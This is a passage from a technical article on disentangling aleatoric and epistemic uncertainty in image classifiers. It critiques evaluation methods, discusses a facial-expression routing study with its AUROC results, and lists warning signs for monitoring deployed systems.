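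de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to using correlation as a test. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty really are high for them, and two accurate scores will be correlated. Nor is it enough for each score to rise with the uncertainty it is meant to measure. Total uncertainty rises with both kinds, so it would pass that test twice without separating anything.

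One proposed test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks that the score for the other stays the same. The first experiment trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. More data should reduce the epistemic score and leave the aleatoric score unchanged. The second experiment randomly changed the labels of up to 100% of the training examples, which should raise the aleatoric score and leave the epistemic score roughly unchanged.

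No method fully passed both experiments. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew, although the images had not become more ambiguous. Ensembles with the entropy split were among the best methods. When de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble on ImageNet from scratch, its epistemic score passed both experiments, but its aleatoric score still changed with the amount of data. Networks starting from pretrained weights behaved differently.

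The objection to correlation is sound, but it probably does not explain all of the 0.78. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the overlap between ambiguous and rare images in ImageNet accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. A low correlation does not prove success either, since random numbers are uncorrelated with any ambiguity score.

De Jong and colleagues compare networks trained on different data, but a sorter has to compare different inputs to the same network. The three-by-three table tests that task directly.

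### Sorting photographs of faces

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, come closer to a realistic test. They trained an ensemble of five classifiers to recognise eight categories of facial expression in FERPlus. Each classifier started from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and had all its layers retrained. An earlier attempt that kept the pretrained layers fixed gave epistemic scores that did not respond to changes in the images. The five classifiers were between 77.6% and 85.3% accurate, and the ensemble was 85.7% accurate.

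The system measures ambiguity by mean entropy and unfamiliarity by disagreement, the two ensemble scores described earlier. Like Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, it tests for unfamiliarity first. It rejects unfamiliar faces and sends them to a person. It defers any remaining faces that are ambiguous, which here means reporting them with their ambiguity, and accepts the most likely label for the rest.

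Inoshita and Ueno compared the scores with the human votes and tested how well each detected corrupted versions of the photographs.

| Test | Ambiguity score | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with annotator disagreement | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| AUROC for faces with high annotator disagreement | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| Mean AUROC for corrupted photographs | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Each score was better at its own task, but the differences were small, especially for corruption. The unfamiliarity score was much better at finding ambiguous faces than corrupted ones. A single network trained on the vote shares matched the ensemble's ambiguity score, with a correlation of 0.671, but had an AUROC of only 0.526 for corruption.

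The unfamiliarity score did better on bigger changes. At the strongest level of five common corruptions, its average AUROC was 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a single network's softmax confidence, although it did worse when something covered the middle of the face. On 176 images without faces, its AUROC was 0.754.

On faces from another collection, the unfamiliarity score had an AUROC of 0.538, close to chance. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because they regard the change as harmless. But accuracy fell to about 71% on that collection, and the score did little to indicate the drop. Some of the drop may come from matching two different lists of emotions.

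They then mixed equal numbers of original and corrupted faces and chose thresholds that rejected 70% of the corrupted ones. The unfamiliarity score kept 18.0% of the ambiguous original faces, compared with 9.8% for softmax confidence. That is about 1.8 times as many, as the paper says, but the system still rejected 82% of the faces it was supposed to keep. Rejecting 70% of all the images at random would have kept 30% of those faces.

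The AUROC for separating corrupted faces from ambiguous original ones was 0.424, so the ambiguous faces tended to look less familiar than the corrupted ones. Inoshita and Ueno also trained a small classifier on seven measures of uncertainty. On two kinds of corruption it hadn't been trained on, it raised the AUROC from 0.431 to 0.476, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The choice of OOD inputs probably made the task harder, because a slightly corrupted face still shows a known expression and a badly blurred one may count as ambiguous. Even so, the result does not show that using two scores works. Only the unfamiliarity threshold decides which faces the system keeps, so the experiment compares one score with another and does not measure how many of the remaining ambiguous faces the second threshold would have deferred. A good unfamiliarity score could reject OOD inputs and keep ambiguous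 ones by itself, contrary to the paper's claim that no single score could. The second score is for separating the ambiguous inputs from the clear ones.

Softmax confidence worked better than the unfamiliarity score when the only goal was to reduce mistakes. The error rate, averaged as the system accepted more faces, was 0.073 when it ranked them by softmax confidence and 0.086 when it ranked them by the unfamiliarity score. For that goal, Inoshita and Ueno recommend a single network with calibrated confidence, which also takes a fifth of the computation to run.

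### Warning signs in use

A sorter that passes its tests can get worse later as the inputs or the network change. These signs are worth investigating:

- The classifier rejects many more ID inputs in a recent labelled sample than the unfamiliarity threshold should allow.
- Reviewers easily agree on labels for inputs that the classifier calls ambiguous, or find many ordinary cats and dogs among those it rejects.
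- A random sample of confident labels contains more mistakes than before.
- The classifier almost stops predicting one class, as with the scans that showed drusen.
- Recent inputs differ from older ones as a group, even though the classifier rejects few of them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) found that a classifier trained to tell two sets of retinal images apart could reliably detect changes in image quality and in the mix of patients.
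- Someone has retrained the network, replaced the camera or changed how the system prepares images, but nobody has checked the thresholds since.
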